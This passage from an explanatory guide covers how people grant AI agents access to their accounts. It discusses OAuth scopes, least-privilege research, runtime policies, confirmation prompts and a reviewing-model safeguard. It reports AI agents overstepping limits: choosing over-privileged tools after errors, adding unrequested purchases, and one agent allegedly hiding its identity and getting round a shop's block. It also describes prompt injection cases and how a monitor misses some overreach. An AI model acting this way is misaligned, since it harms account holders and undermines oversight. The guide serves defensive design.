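The routes also differ in what happens after the first connection. A login code is a short number that a service sends by text message, email or app to confirm who is logging in. A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to distinguish people from software.

| Route | How to revoke access | Login codes and CAPTCHAs | When the site changes |
|---|---|---|---|
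| Connector with an access token | Revoke the token in the service's settings; the password stays the same | The account holder enters a code once, at sign-in; later requests rarely meet a CAPTCHA | A redesign has no effect; a change to the programming interface can stop the connector |
| Logged-in browser | Log out, or end the session from the service's list of devices | The account holder logs in; the site may check again before a payment | The agent may adapt, or may click the wrong thing |
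| Whole computer | Remove the agent's system permissions and log out of every site it could reach | The agent may be able to read codes that arrive on the computer | As for a browser, with app and system updates as well |
| Shared password | Change the password and end all sessions | A login from a new device often triggers a code that the account holder has to supply | A new login page may stop the agent; after login, as for a browser |
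| Separate account | Stop sharing, or close the agent's account | Codes can go to the agent's own address; creating the account may involve a CAPTCHA | Depends on whether the agent uses a connector or a browser |

In the best case, the agent uses a token, and revoking it affects only the software that holds it. But the standard method revokes one token at a time. Chen and colleagues note that Alice has no standard way to cancel "the picnic" and withdraw every permission that belongs to it. An account holder who calls off the conference has to disconnect the calendar and the mailbox separately, so the list should include where to disconnect each one. If the agent uses a password, changing it may not end the agent's access, because some services leave existing sessions open.

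If a login code arrives by email and the agent can't read email, it is better for the agent to pause while the account holder types in the code than to be given access to the mailbox. The code is supposed to show that whoever entered the password also controls the account holder's phone or mailbox. An agent with access to both the password and the mailbox can pass that check on its own, which removes much of the protection. It is also better for the agent to pause at a CAPTCHA. The agent may well be able to solve it, but the site put it there to keep software out.

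When a site changes, a connector usually fails with an error that someone will notice. A browser agent that works from screenshots copes better with a moved button because it doesn't depend on the button's exact position, but it may misread the new page and carry on. If an airline redesigns its checkout and preselects $30 of travel insurance, the agent may buy the insurance along with the flight.

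For the conference trip, connectors suit the calendar and the email to the organiser, preferably with an email token that can send mail but can't read it. The agent can search for flights and hotels in a separate browser profile with no logins, and can book them there too if the sites offer guest checkout. This way, the account holder doesn't have to share a password or give the agent access to the whole computer.

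### When the service objects

With a connector, the service has agreed to the connection, at least in general, because it built the interface and issued the token. With a browser or a password, an account holder can let an agent in even if the service objects. Axios reports that the restaurant booking site Resy has said it will delete the accounts of people who use automated agents. Someone whose agent books a table through a browser or with a password could therefore lose their account as well as the reservation.

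Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity tests whether the account holder's permission is enough. According to Kaba, Amazon alleges that in August 2025 it found Comet's agent working in its shop while identifying itself as the Google Chrome browser. Amazon says Perplexity refused to identify the agent when asked, and that after Amazon blocked it, Perplexity released a version within 24 hours that got around the block. Amazon sent these allegations to Perplexity on 31 October 2025 and sued in November.

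Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 federal law against unauthorised computer access, and on a similar Californian law. It mainly argued that customers can't authorise a company to enter Amazon's systems when Amazon has told that company to stay out. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a precedent for this argument, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the Ninth Circuit appeals court let Facebook shut out a company even though users had voluntarily shared their passwords with it.

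Amazon also argued that Comet made shopping worse and less safe. Kaba wrote that the agent might miss the best price and didn't offer to add a product to an existing delivery. The letter cited reports that hostile web content could hijack Comet. RetailWire reports that Amazon also said it had to build new ways to detect and exclude automated traffic, because its advertisers pay only when people see their adverts.

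Perplexity answered that it had never entered Amazon's computers. It argued in a filing quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) that "the only relevant access to Amazon's servers was by users of the Comet browser." It compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address and card details at checkout. It also called the lawsuit an attempt to stop customers from using a rival to Amazon's AI tools.

On 9 March 2026, the district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. The order barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. It never took full effect. On 17 March, Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported that the Ninth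 Circuit had paused the order during Perplexity's appeal.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that the court was the first federal appeals court to consider how the law applies to such agents. The judges read "access" as entering a computer system, and the law as applying to a person who does so rather than to a tool. The Comet browser on the user's own computer requests pages from Amazon, while Perplexity's servers only receive screenshots and return instructions. The judges therefore concluded that the user accessed Amazon, with the agent's help.

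The court also distinguished *Power Ventures* on this basis, since the company's own systems in that case had caused messages to go out directly on Facebook (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). The judges also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing that website owners are best placed to guard against "rogue actions" by agents (MLex, 2026). The court refused on 10 September, leaving the August decision in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

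The decision concerned a temporary order and covered only the two anti-hacking laws, so it does not establish a general right to send an agent to any site. The case continues, and Cooley points out that Amazon can still claim Perplexity broke its terms of service. The result might differ for an agent with more autonomy, or for one whose maker's servers contact the site directly.

That last possibility matters for Muse, which runs on Meta's cloud computers rather than the user's own. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon began blocking the agent on 20 September, after Meta declined Amazon's request to remove its shop from Muse. Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture customers' credentials. Meta has said that Muse can't see the credentials, but that doesn't quite answer the complaint, since Amazon objects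 to Meta storing them at all. Amazon also plans to block shopping agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, accusing it of misleading the appeals court. Constantin writes that this complaint and the block on Muse both rely more on contract law than on hacking law. The dispute therefore involves account holders, who are parties to the contract. Muse users saw a message stating that "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use" and that customers had agreed to those conditions. Before choosing the browser route for a shop, airline or booking site, the account holder should read what its terms say about automated access. If the terms forbid it, they should use a connector or make the purchase themselves.

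## Setting the agent's permissions

A service offers only the permissions its developers have defined, and these seldom match exactly the operations an agent needs to perform. Whoever sets up the agent has to choose the closest match and then use rules outside the service to block any operations the agent doesn't need.

### How OAuth issues a token

When someone connects a calendar to an assistant through OAuth, the process usually goes like this:

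1. The account holder picks the calendar in the assistant's settings. The assistant opens the calendar provider's sign-in page and passes it a list of scopes.
2. The account holder signs in on the provider's own page, so the assistant never receives the password.
3. The page shows the scopes, and the account holder approves or refuses them.
4. The provider sends the browser back to the assistant with a short-lived code.
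5. The assistant exchanges the code for an access token directly with the provider's authorisation server. The token itself doesn't pass through the browser's address bar, where other software might see it.
6. The assistant attaches the token to each request. The calendar service checks that the token is still valid and that its scopes cover the request.

Access tokens often expire within hours, but in step 5 the provider may also issue a refresh token, which the assistant can use to get new access tokens without asking the user again. A connection someone made for a single trip can therefore still work a year later.

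Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which any software with a copy can use. In *Stateful Least Privilege Authorization for the Cloud*, Cao, Meng and colleagues give the example that when a person links Zoom to Google Calendar, Zoom receives a token with broad access to that person's data. They trace this broad access to OAuth, which doesn't give developers the means to request and enforce minimal access.

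### Why scopes approved in advance fit agents poorly

Scopes suit an app that does the same few things every day, because its developer can list the scopes it needs before anyone installs it. An agent works out its steps as it goes, so it can either request broad scopes at the start, most of which it may never use, or ask for more during the task.

OAuth makes it awkward for an agent to request more permissions later. In the picnic example from Chen and colleagues, Alice can only grant or deny the assistant's request to book a park. She can't ask which park it chose or whether there is a fee, because OAuth has no step for such questions.

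Many scopes are also too coarse. *OAuthHub* (2026) compares the permissions that apps in Google's marketplace hold with the ones they need. Slack's add-on for Google Drive can see, edit, create and delete all of a person's files, but it only needs to create files or change who can see them. Canvas also requests full Drive permissions, but when a student submits an assignment, it only reads files so the student can select one.

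Finer scopes would instead give users too many permissions to approve. Chen and colleagues give the example of Bob, whose home has hundreds of connected devices. If every function of every device had its own scope, he would have thousands to approve. Other software would still have to enforce conditions, such as starting the coffee maker only at 7 a.m. on weekdays.

### Narrowing access from the tool list to the sub-agent

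Because scopes are so broad, least privilege has to apply at several levels. The simplest is the list of tools the model receives. An agent that only searches for flights doesn't need a tool for sending email, so the software that runs the model can leave that tool out.

Withholding the tools an agent doesn't need isn't enough when the task requires a powerful one. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of agent frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build agents. The audited frameworks can restrict which tools an agent has, but by default they don't check whether each call to a tool is authorised. An agent given an email tool to write to the conference organiser can also use it to write to anyone else, any number of times.

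A check on each tool call can depend on what has already happened, for example by allowing one flight booking and blocking the next. It can also depend on the arguments, the inputs the model fills in. The important argument is the recipient for an email, the amount for a payment, and the date for a calendar entry.

Permissions should also limit the data the agent receives. For the conference trip, a connector can return only the busy times, without the titles, guests or notes. It should remove those details before the result reaches the model, because the agent could later put anything it reads into an email or web form.

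Some agents pass parts of a task to other agents, called sub-agents. A sub-agent should receive only the permissions its part requires, and never more than the agent that created it has. Surapani and colleagues warn that sub-agents may have separate memories and credentials, so their authority could drift from what the person delegated.

*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes a way to prevent this in coding agents. Its system, CapScope, predicts the access a task will need and uses that prediction as the upper limit for the whole task. Sub-agents can only receive permissions within that limit. CapScope sets the limit before the agent reads any project files or tool results, so an instruction hidden in a file cannot change it.

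### When no grant is the smallest

Least privilege means giving an agent the smallest set of permissions that lets it finish its task. Xu (2026) shows in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* that sometimes no single smallest set exists.

Xu defines a grant's footprint as the set of all operations it permits. The footprint A(F) of a grant F is the union of M(s) over every scope s in F, where M(s) is the set of operations that s permits. A grant is sufficient for a task T if its footprint contains every operation in the task (T ⊆ A(F)). One grant is smaller than another if its footprint is a proper subset of the other's.

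Suppose the task is to list and create calendar events, and the service offers only two scopes:

| | List events | Create events | Delete events | Share the calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task | Needed | Needed | | |
| Grant A | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Grant B | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A and B together | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Permission sets A and B are each sufficient. Holding both is excessive, since the combination includes everything in either one. But neither set is smaller than the other, because only A permits deletion and only B permits sharing. Counting operations doesn't help, because each set permits three.

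The choice depends on which harm matters more. Someone who has a backup of the calendar and several medical appointments in it might risk deletion to avoid sharing, while someone whose colleagues can already see the calendar might choose the opposite. The service could make this choice unnecessary by offering a permission that covers only listing and creating events. Xu points out that a provider can always do this by adding a permission for just the operations that the competing grants have in common.

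To find out how often the problem occurs, Xu used Google's and Microsoft's published tables of the permissions that authorise each operation. Google's tables cover 23,852 operations in 517 programming interfaces. Microsoft's list 919 permissions for Graph, its interface to services such as Outlook and Teams. Xu grouped related operations into tasks, then worked out every minimal grant for each task, meaning every grant that is sufficient for the task but would not be if it were reduced in any way.

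Of the 2,822 Google tasks that Xu built from complete sets of operations on one resource, 3.2% had no unique smallest grant. For Microsoft Graph, the share was 29.8% when software acts for someone with a work account, 30.7% when it acts on its own and 33.3% when it acts for someone with a personal account. The last figure is the most relevant to a household assistant but the least certain, because it comes from only 24 tasks.

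Grants that allow the same task can differ widely in how much else they permit. For editing a message in a Teams channel, one minimal grant permits 6 operations and another permits 265. The grant that permits more operations is sometimes arguably safer, because fewer of them change anything. For reading the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, one grant permits 286 operations, 144 of which change something, while the alternative permits 565, of which only 61 do.

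A provider's own risk rating may not help in choosing which permissions to grant. Microsoft gives its permissions a privilege level from 1 to 4. Where a task could be done with any of several minimal grants, 67.4% of the competing pairs had the same level for work accounts, and 74.4% did for software acting on its own. In one such pair, one grant allows 355 operations and the other allows 11, but both are level 4.

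These percentages describe the published tables. Xu had no records of the tasks people give real agents, so the problem might be much more or less common for an assistant that mostly reads calendars.

### How six models chose

Xu also had six leading models choose between grants. In one test, every option was minimal and the models saw only the permissions' names, which are often the only information an agent has. They picked the grant with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time and the one with the most 20.6%. When Xu also showed the number of operations in each option, the models picked the one with the fewest 79.9% of the time.

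In another test, models chose between minimal grants and unnecessarily large ones, with instructions to pick the grant that added the least authority. They picked a minimal grant in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. A benchmark that checks only for excess permissions would give them a nearly perfect score.

Xu then compared the same choices on four measures of risk: how many operations a grant permits, how many of those change something, how many services it reaches and whether it includes administrative powers. In 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good as the chosen one on all four measures and better on at least one. This can happen even with a minimal grant, because "minimal" means only that no other sufficient grant permits just some of the same operations and nothing else. Another sufficient grant can permit far fewer operations if at least one of them is not in the minimal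 grant.

The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer every time in 73.7% of cases when Xu repeated a question five times with some randomness in the output. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because the models chose from a list of grants that would all work, while a deployed agent must write its own request. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to the person who approves the grant.

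### Calculating the permissions a plan needs

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, replace the model's judgement with a calculation. Their system runs between the agent and the services and keeps the account holder's real credentials away from the agent. It works in five steps:

1. The agent submits a plan of the tool calls it intends to make.
2. MiniScope looks up the scopes that permit each call, using a table it has built from the services' public documentation.
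3. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers the plan.
4. MiniScope asks the account holder to approve any new scope once, for this session or always, or to refuse it.
5. It checks every call against the approved scopes and forwards only the permitted ones, with the real credentials attached.

The solver chooses scopes by integer linear programming, a standard optimisation method. Each scope v has a variable x(v), which is 1 if the solver selects the scope and 0 if it doesn't. The solver minimises the sum of cost(v) × x(v), where cost(v) depends on the number of operations the scope permits. For each call, the selection must include at least one scope that permits it.

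Setting an agent's permissions by eye is harder than it sounds. Different scopes can allow the same operation, as they do for 24 of Google Calendar's 37 operations, and scope names can mislead. Zhu and colleagues found that Microsoft's Mail.ReadWrite doesn't include everything in Mail.Read, although its name suggests that it does.

MiniScope was tested on synthetic requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Google Calendar and Slack. It added 1–6% to the time a task took. When language models chose the scopes instead, commercial models such as GPT-5 found the best set for 70–83% of requests, and open models for 20–34%. Those models are now more than a year old, but a solver also has the advantage of giving the same answer every time.

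Zhu and colleagues also ran the solver on connectors in ChatGPT and Claude and found six that requested more permissions than their tools required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions for 50 operations when it needed 32, and its Google Calendar connector requested 12 when it needed 5. Both could modify and delete data, although ChatGPT's interface described them as read-only. Claude's Google Drive connector had an optional scope for changing and deleting files, which went beyond its advertised abilities. The companies may have changed these connectors since December 2025, so an account holder should read the current consent screen rather than rely on the app's description.

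MiniScope doesn't protect against harmful calls within an approved scope. If the account holder has approved sending email, the agent can still send a message to the wrong person. The solver also hides the kind of choice Xu describes. In the calendar example, grants A and B both permit three operations, so the solver would score them equally and pick one arbitrarily. Xu suggests that MiniScope's approval prompt should show both grants.

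### Models that reach for the more powerful tool

Even when an agent's permissions are well chosen, it may have several tools that could do the same job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a benchmark that tests which ones models use. Each of its 544 scenarios gives the model a task and six simulated tools, any of which can complete it. Three of the tools have ordinary permissions and three have broader ones, such as administrator access or the power to skip an approval step.

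The ordinary tools sometimes return a temporary error, such as a failed connection. A model fails the test if it uses a powerful tool within five turns while it still has an untried ordinary one. Of 11 models, 6 failed in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had the highest rate at 64.9%, while GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed below 10%.

Errors made the problem much worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying a single ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. An agent that behaves well in a demonstration may therefore behave differently when the calendar service is unreliable.

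General safety training didn't stop models from using unnecessarily powerful tools. After one small model was trained to refuse harmful requests, its harm score fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its use of such tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at the problem worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's use of them to 27.0%. Account holders can't retrain a commercial model, though, so a remedy that doesn't require retraining would be more useful to them.

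Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested such a remedy on eight models with the same scenarios. They labelled each tool's description with its type of access (read, write or administer) and a privilege rating from 1 to 10. They also tried instructing the models to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry a failed tool before using a more powerful one. In their main test, the first call to each ordinary tool failed and a second call succeeded.

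The results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, show the difference between delaying the use of a powerful tool and avoiding it:

| What the model received | Used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones | Used a powerful tool at any point | Finished without a powerful tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
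| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

With labels alone, models tried more of the ordinary tools but usually still ended up using a powerful one. The instruction made them more likely to retry, and the labels and instruction together generally worked best. However, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished more tasks without a powerful tool when they received only the instruction.

The content of the labels mattered. Labels giving each tool's response time, which is unrelated to privilege, didn't reduce the problem on any model and increased it on some. With 30% of their values replaced by random numbers, the privilege labels still kept most of their benefit on the two models tested this way.

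The exact rates depend on how researchers run the models. Llama-3.1-8B failed in 55.9% of the original benchmark's scenarios but in only 12.9% of the same scenarios in the later study. But in both studies, even the better models sometimes used more power than they needed. Five of the eight models in the later study used a powerful tool in more than two-thirds of tasks, even under the best conditions. Labels and instructions are worth adding, but dangerous tools still need a block that doesn't depend on the model.

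### Runtime policies

A runtime policy can block tool calls that an agent isn't permitted to make. The Progent system (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks the name and arguments of every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls that meet certain conditions, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

In an example from the Progent paper, a person asks an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be sent on Slack, so the agent now needs to read other emails and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the right Slack account, a new rule allows it to post only to that account. One of the emails it reads contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the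 attempt.

A language model writes these rules from the person's request and updates them as the agent learns more. Hostile text could mislead that model too, so a separate program, an SMT solver, uses logic to check whether each new policy allows any call that the old one didn't. Progent automatically applies updates that only narrow the agent's access, but updates that widen it need approval.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and ASB, two benchmarks that plant hostile instructions in what an agent reads. On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attackers' success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, where attacks had worked 70.3% of the time, only 3.9% still succeeded. The agents remained about as useful as before. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, which suggests that a person could review them without constant interruption.

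The guarantee covers only changes that widen access. If the first policy is too loose, the solver will not reject it. Developers can also set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, which removes the protection. A call that satisfies the rules may still do harm, for example by sending private information to a permitted recipient.

Rules that check a tool call's arguments work best when those arguments describe the action. A booking tool might take a date and a price, which a rule can check. Such rules are less useful for a browser agent, whose call may contain only a point on the screen to click.

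### Permissions that end with the task

Checking each call doesn't limit how long the agent keeps its access. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes the two: every call can be properly authorised even when the agent holds a permission long after it stopped needing it. Someone who takes control of the agent in November could still use an email permission granted for a conference in May, which the account holder no longer needs.

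The Model Context Protocol recommends that agents start with minimal permissions and request more as needed. Xu tested whether choosing permissions one step at a time leaves an agent with too many, using 23,448 artificial workflows for Google services. In 98.8–99.5% of cases, taking the narrowest option at each step led to the smallest grant for the whole workflow. Xu didn't run the same test on Microsoft's permissions, which overlap more.

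An agent that starts with few permissions still needs a rule for when they end. MiniScope's "allow this session" option discards a permission when the conversation closes. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a more elaborate scheme, in which an agent would hold a small baseline of permissions and lease extra ones for a limited time. Each lease would use up part of a budget, and more powerful permissions would use more of it. The agent would see these amounts while it planned, so it could choose a route that used less of the budget or give a permission back early. No one has yet tested how well this works.

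When an agent's permission to read a calendar expires, the events it has already read remain in the text it is working from. Under the proposal, the system would therefore treat the session as exposed to private data until someone discards that text, and sub-agents would inherit the same status. Users of today's assistants can get part of this benefit by starting a new conversation for each task and switching off any long-term memory feature.

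### Conditions and identities in the token

Progent's rules work outside the service, whereas Rich Authorization Requests, an extension to OAuth, let software put detailed conditions into its request for a token so that the service itself can enforce them. The request can specify an action, a date and a maximum price instead of a scope such as "book hotels".

*AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes using this extension to carry complete rules for agents, such as one that lets an agent add an item to a shopping basket only if it costs $50 or less. The service would evaluate the rule at each request. An ordinary scope could still set an outer boundary, and the rule would specify what the agent may do inside it.

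A token can also identify who is acting. A token that names only the account holder amounts to impersonation, while one that names both the person and the agent, as South recommends, records a delegation. In the proposal from Liu and colleagues, a field called "sub", for subject, contains the account holder's identity at the service, and a field called "act", for actor, contains the agent's. A simplified token for the hotel on the conference trip might contain the following, with invented names for the booking fields:

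```
{
  "sub": "account-holder-4417",
  "act": { "sub": "travel-assistant" },
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "hotel_booking",
    "actions": ["reserve"],
    "nights": 2,
    "max_total_usd": 420
  }]
}
```

With this token, the hotel could refuse a three-night booking and record that the assistant made a reservation on the account holder's behalf. It could also let the assistant book rooms but not change the account's password. The "act" field identifies a piece of software but doesn't mark it as an AI agent, and Chen and colleagues note that OAuth has no standard way to mark software as one.

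These ideas are at very different stages, which matters to someone who has to set up an agent now:

| Mechanism | Status | Use today |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 and scopes | Published internet standard | Most connectors rely on it |
| Rich Authorization Requests | Published internet standard | Only where the service and the connector both support it |
| Tokens with an "act" field | Part of OAuth's published standard for exchanging tokens | Only where the service issues and checks them |
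| Chen and colleagues' use cases | Individual draft from August 2026 | Describes gaps and offers no mechanism |
| Liu and colleagues' framework | Individual draft from July 2026 | A proposal for combining existing extensions and new drafts |
| MiniScope, Progent and CapScope | Research systems | For developers who can build them into an agent |
| Elastic least privilege | Research concept | None yet |

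Anyone can submit an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and the draft expires after six months unless someone updates or replaces it. A product that claims to follow one is therefore not following a standard.

### The grant for the conference trip

Suppose the account holder uses Google for email and calendar. Google has a calendar scope that reveals only busy times, and another, calendar.app.created, that lets an app create new calendars and manage the events on them. With the second, the agent can put the trip on a separate calendar but can't change the 4 p.m. meeting. A scope for editing events on the main calendar would also work, but it would let the agent change or delete existing appointments. For email, Google's gmail.send scope lets the agent send messages but not read them.

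| Operation | Access from the service | Rule outside the service |
|---|---|---|
| Read busy times | Busy-times scope | Only from the day before the conference to the day after |
| Read session times, search flights and hotels | None; a browser profile with no logins | No access to email or calendar tools from web pages |
| Buy the flight and reserve the hotel | None; guest checkout | One return flight and one two-night stay, within $900 in total |
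| Add the trip to the calendar | calendar.app.created | Only on the conference dates and travel days, with no guests |
| Email the organiser | gmail.send | One message, to the address the account holder typed in |

If the agent hands the hotel search to a sub-agent, the sub-agent gets the browser profile, the dates and the price limit. It doesn't need the traveller's date of birth or either Google account permission.

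The rule for bookings is the hardest to enforce because the agent books by clicking through a website. The agent must get the user's confirmation before each purchase, and a payment method with its own spending limit would be even safer.

The account holder may not be able to grant exactly these permissions. Most connectors request a fixed set of scopes, although some consent screens let people untick individual ones. If the calendar connector requires full access, the account holder can still set its tools for editing and deleting events to "block" in the assistant. This stops the agent from using them, but the token still permits both actions, so a thief who copied it could delete the calendar. It may then be better to add the five or six entries by hand.

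The email permission should end once the organiser has the arrival time, and the calendar permissions the day after the conference. Closing the chat may not end them, because the agent may hold a refresh token that lets it renew its access. The account holder has to remove that access in the Google account's settings. If the airline moves the flight after the email permission ends, the agent won't be able to read the notice, and the account holder will have to pass on the new time.

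## Deciding when the agent must ask first

Even with well-chosen permissions, an agent can put the wrong arrival time in its one email to the organiser or buy a $380 ticket for the wrong week. A confirmation prompt helps catch such a mistake only if it includes enough detail to reveal the error and the account holder reads the prompt.

### What a confirmation should show

A prompt that reads "Allow the assistant to use the booking tool?" gives the account holder nothing to check. For the flight to the conference, a useful one would contain details like these, with invented values:

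| Detail | What the account holder sees |
|---|---|
| Exact action | Buy one return ticket on the airline's own site |
| Flights | Out Wednesday 7:10 p.m., back Friday 8:30 p.m. |
| Price | $380 in total, including taxes |
| Terms | One cabin bag; date changes cost $75 |
| Undoing it | Free cancellation for 24 hours, then no refund |
| Original instruction | "No more than $900 in total"; $520 would remain for the hotel |

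For an email, the prompt should contain the recipient's full address and the whole text.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much such details help a reviewer. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both acceptable, so the reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

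Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool inputs as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
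| The same facts as the log, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last design quotes the original instruction and takes the pending action from recorded tool calls rather than the agent's description. It states the combined effect in one sentence ("The attachment was built from raw invoice rows") and links it to the evidence. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The further gain from rearranging that information is uncertain, because the plausible range after adjustment ran from about 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Even with the best prompt, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

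Approval prompts written for programmers make this harder. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and people's files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command instead of what the command would do. In 80, users had switched on automatic approval.

### Where in the task it should come

Many agents work through a whole task and let the user check only the result. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise agents this way, and seven disliked it. When the result was wrong, participants usually read through the steps from the beginning, found the first error, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. In a travel task, the agent recorded in its list of steps that it had clicked July 4th, but the screenshot showed July 9th. When an agent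 asks the user to confirm a booking, it should therefore take the details from the booking page.

Errors also accumulate. If an agent gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, it gets all ten right only about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). Zhou and colleagues built a model to schedule when the user should check the agent's work. For each possible gap between two checks, it adds up the time the user spends checking, finding the first error and waiting for the agent to redo the work, weighting each possible error by its probability. It then works backwards from the last step to find the schedule with the lowest total time.

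In a test, 48 people worked with simulated agents to fill a shopping cart, edit images and play a cooking video game. Checks during the task cut completion time by 13.54% compared with one check at the end, and 39 people preferred them. In the model, the agent can redo any step, but it can't redo the purchase of a non-refundable ticket. An irreversible action needs its own check immediately beforehand, when the agent has the final price and terms. If either changes after the account holder approves, the agent should ask again.

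For the conference trip, the agent should find both the flight and the hotel before it asks to buy either. If it buys the flight first and then finds only rooms at $290 a night, the account holder has a $380 ticket and no way to stay within budget.

### Asking every time or by type of action

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared asking the user about every action, which seems the most cautious choice, with two alternatives. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as adding $12 travel insurance or reading bank transactions.

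People in one group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a language model allowed 8 of the actions and left 10 for the person to decide. People in the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four types of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

| | Every action | Model decides what to pass on | Rules by type |
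|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setting rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The rules did worst mainly because people seldom used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. The model referred all seven overreaching actions to the user, and people still approved 46% of those requests.

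Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. Nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which Yan counted as overreach because the task didn't include it. Yan also recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment, and the difference between the rules and the model was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Still, the experiment suggests that an account holder who knows the agent should never delete anything should set deletion to "never" during setup, because an "ask" rule only postpones the decision.

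### Approving a plan once

The agent can also present its whole plan before it starts. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, offers this, and the user can edit the plan and still interrupt later. People seem to engage with plans more than with requests to approve single actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. These rates don't directly measure attention, since people expect to revise a plan and most individual commands are harmless.

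Reviewing a plan first also helps with errands because many mistakes begin with a misunderstanding. If the plan for the conference trip wrongly includes a Thursday morning flight, the account holder can correct it before the agent searches. But an early plan can't include prices or cancellation terms the agent hasn't found yet. An account holder who approved "book a suitable hotel" hasn't approved a particular $420 room, so the agent still needs confirmation before it books.

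### Letting a second model decide

The remaining option is to have another model review each action and stop only the risky ones. Anthropic calls its version auto mode, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the original design:

1. Fixed rules allow actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, and edits inside the user's project.
2. For everything else, a reviewing model makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt.
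3. If it blocks the action, it examines the same information again and reasons at greater length before deciding.
4. If the action remains blocked, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it has to stop and ask the person.

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the content the agent has read. This prevents the agent from persuading the reviewer to approve an action, and keeps hostile text on a web page away from the reviewer.

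Anthropic found that the full system wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. The system missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, though this is a small sample, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. In the misses, the reviewer had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something in the conversation as permission. For example, a user might have said "Clean up the PR" (tidy a proposed code change), which doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

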